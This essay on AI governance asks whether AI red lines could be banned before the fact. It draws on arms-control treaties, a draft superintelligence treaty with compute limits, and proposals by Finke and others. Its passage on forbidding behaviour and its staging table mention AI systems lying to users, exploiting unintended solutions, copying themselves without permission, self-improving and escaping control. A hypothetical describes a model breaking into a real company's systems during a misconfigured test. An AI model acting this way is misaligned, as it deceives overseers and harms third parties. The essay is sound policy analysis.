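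The draft mainly limits computation. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs as it adjusts a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

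The draft is so strict because it has to prevent every violation. American officials accepted a ban on bombs in orbit without inspection partly because a few hidden bombs would not have changed the military balance. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could lead to human extinction. If they are right, a treaty that most states obey most of the time would not be enough. Most of the older bans set no precedent for such close monitoring.

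Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such a limit should end. He or she surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because its purpose had been achieved. Two of the treaties did restrict future technology. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of ships and guns that nobody had built yet, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles.

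Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The scientists who proposed a pause in heritable genome editing in 2019 also suggested about five years, but governments never adopted their plan. Under Finke's proposal, a state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest builder has needed roughly four months to complete a frontier data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

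Koh and Walton (2026) argue more generally, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, that technology leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international efforts to regulate it. Warnings from inside a field have helped before. Most biologists complied when Paul Berg's group requested a pause in 1974, but they were mainly academics, who lost less by waiting than a company does when its competitors carry on.

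Much of the research on AI governance looks to nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many uses, private firms build it, it changes quickly, and software is hard to detect. Hatz answers that a precedent can be useful even if it isn't similar, because it can also show what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China could see an AI treaty the same way if it froze countries' current positions in AI.

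States have never agreed to a preemptive ban on anything like general AI. The environmental warfare treaty mostly forbids things nobody could do, and states had little reason to put missiles on the seabed before they banned it. No preemptive ban has held back a technology that was practical, profitable and wanted by every major power. No precedent matches AI as a whole, but several of the features that make AI hard to ban have appeared separately in earlier cases.

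### One technology, many uses

Under the older weapons bans, states gave up particular uses of rockets, reactors and lasers but kept the underlying technology. Some AI red lines would work the same way. For instance, a rule against machines launching nuclear weapons would not restrict how hospitals and software companies use AI.

A limit on training is harder to confine to harmful uses, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. The closest precedent is human cloning, where governments all opposed cloning babies but could not agree on a treaty because the same technique was also used in medical research.

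Scher and colleagues try to limit what countries would give up by leaving current AI available and allowing exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. This could make a treaty more acceptable, but it would also give negotiators more to argue about, since each government would want exceptions for its own industries.

### Companies instead of armies

The Pentagon could end the laser rifle program by ordering its own army to stop. But private companies build most frontier AI, and a treaty can bind them only through the governments that regulate them. The superintelligence draft would therefore require each state to prevent anyone in its territory from doing forbidden work.

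Geoengineering and embryo editing are the closest precedents here, and they show how companies can avoid such rules by working in another country. Make Sunsets moved its balloon launches from Mexico to the United States, and the embryo-editing company Preventive reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. In both fields, a small team with modest equipment can start work almost anywhere.

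A frontier AI company would find it harder to move unnoticed. It needs thousands of specialised chips, a large data centre and a great deal of electricity, and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. In this respect AI may be easier to control than the biological technologies, but only while training a powerful model requires so much hardware.

### Limits that go out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. A company could then train it without permission under the treaty's unchanged limits. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. The bans on blinding lasers and environmental warfare do not restrict research, so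 they offer no precedent for this.

The balloon bans are the clearest warning about the speed of technological change, because airships had improved by the time governments met to renew the first ban. Finke's five-year limit could face the same problem. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand.

A treaty can include a way to update its limits. In the superintelligence draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. The London Protocol's amendment on ocean fertilisation provides a slower process, in which members can add new techniques to a list. But that amendment has been pending ratification since 2013, and the process is of little use until the amendment is in force.

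### Forbidding a behaviour

Many proposed red lines concern how an AI system behaves, such as whether it copies itself without permission or misleads its developers. None of the older bans regulates what a machine does without anyone intending it. Inspectors in Antarctica can look for missiles, but a tendency to deceive is much harder to detect because an AI system might show it only in rare situations.

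The environmental warfare treaty is the closest precedent, because it defines the forbidden act largely by its effects. But the scale of those effects becomes clear only after an attack, and judging an AI system by its effects would be too late if it had escaped control.

Article 2 of the laser protocol is a more useful model for AI than Article 1, which campaigners usually cite. Article 1 depends on what a weapon's designers intended, so a similar rule would not cover behaviour that an AI system's developers did not expect. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against blinding people with lawful lasers. An equivalent for AI could require governments to make companies test for dangerous behaviour and contain the systems during the tests. A state that let a company skip these precautions would be in breach even if no harm followed.

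Such a rule would still need a definition of dangerous behaviour. Finke notes that nobody has a specification of AI capabilities that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit computation instead because it is easier to measure, but their limit would stop some harmless large models and could miss a dangerous small one.

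### A technology that governments want

The difference in expected value is the hardest objection to answer. In the seven cases where most leading powers supported a preemptive treaty, those powers had other ways to achieve what the banned technology offered. There is no obvious substitute for the economic and military gains that governments expect from more capable AI. The closest precedent among the early bans is the 1907 vote on balloons, when the leading air powers refused to give up a weapon that had begun to look useful.

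Scher and colleagues reply that nobody would win a race to superintelligence. If the country that builds it cannot control it, governments lose nothing by giving it up, and each has a reason to stop its rivals as well as itself. The ABM Treaty offers some support for this. Both superpowers saw value in missile defence, but each feared that the other's defences would set off a larger arms race. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

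This reply works only if governments believe it. The two superpowers already knew what nuclear missiles could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence. A leader who thinks people could control one will see an enormous advantage in building it first. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

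### Which AI red lines would still be preemptive?

The proposed red lines are at very different stages. The table sorts some of them by what had happened by early December 2026.

| Stage | Examples | What a ban would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Already in use | Weapons that select targets themselves, in the broad sense; chatbots that pass as human | Make current users stop or change what they do |
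| Seen in incidents or tests | AI systems lying to their users; AI systems exploiting unintended solutions to a task | Prevent failures that developers did not intend |
| Not known to exist | AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons; superintelligence | Stop the first case |

A ban on something in the first row could still be worthwhile, as the later treaties on gas and landmines were, but it would no longer be preemptive.

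The examples in the second row come from Scher and colleagues, who note that current models do both despite their developers' best efforts. In a more serious hypothetical case, a company tells a model to break into a simulated network as a security test, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's systems instead.

It is debatable whether this imaginary break-in would cross the red line proposed by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which concerns seriously damaging cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own. People set the model a hacking task but did not mean it to attack a real target. A ban based on the developer's purpose would not cover the break-in, and one based on effects would cover it only if it did enough damage. A duty to take precautions would be the easiest to apply, because a person could have found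 the configuration error before the test began.

A ban on such attacks would still be preemptive after an accident like this, because one accident would not mean the attacks were in wide use. Blinding lasers were already on sale when states banned them in 1995. The red line against AI that improves itself without human approval may not stay preemptive for long. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which prominent figures condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

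Superintelligence and machine control of nuclear weapons both belong in the last row, but their prospects for a ban are very different. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not binding, and neither country could easily check the other's command system. Even so, it resembles the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, because neither government is known to want what it renounced and both can deter an attack without it. A treaty on this point would probably be the easiest AI red line to agree on, but it might change very little because it would ban something neither government is known to want.
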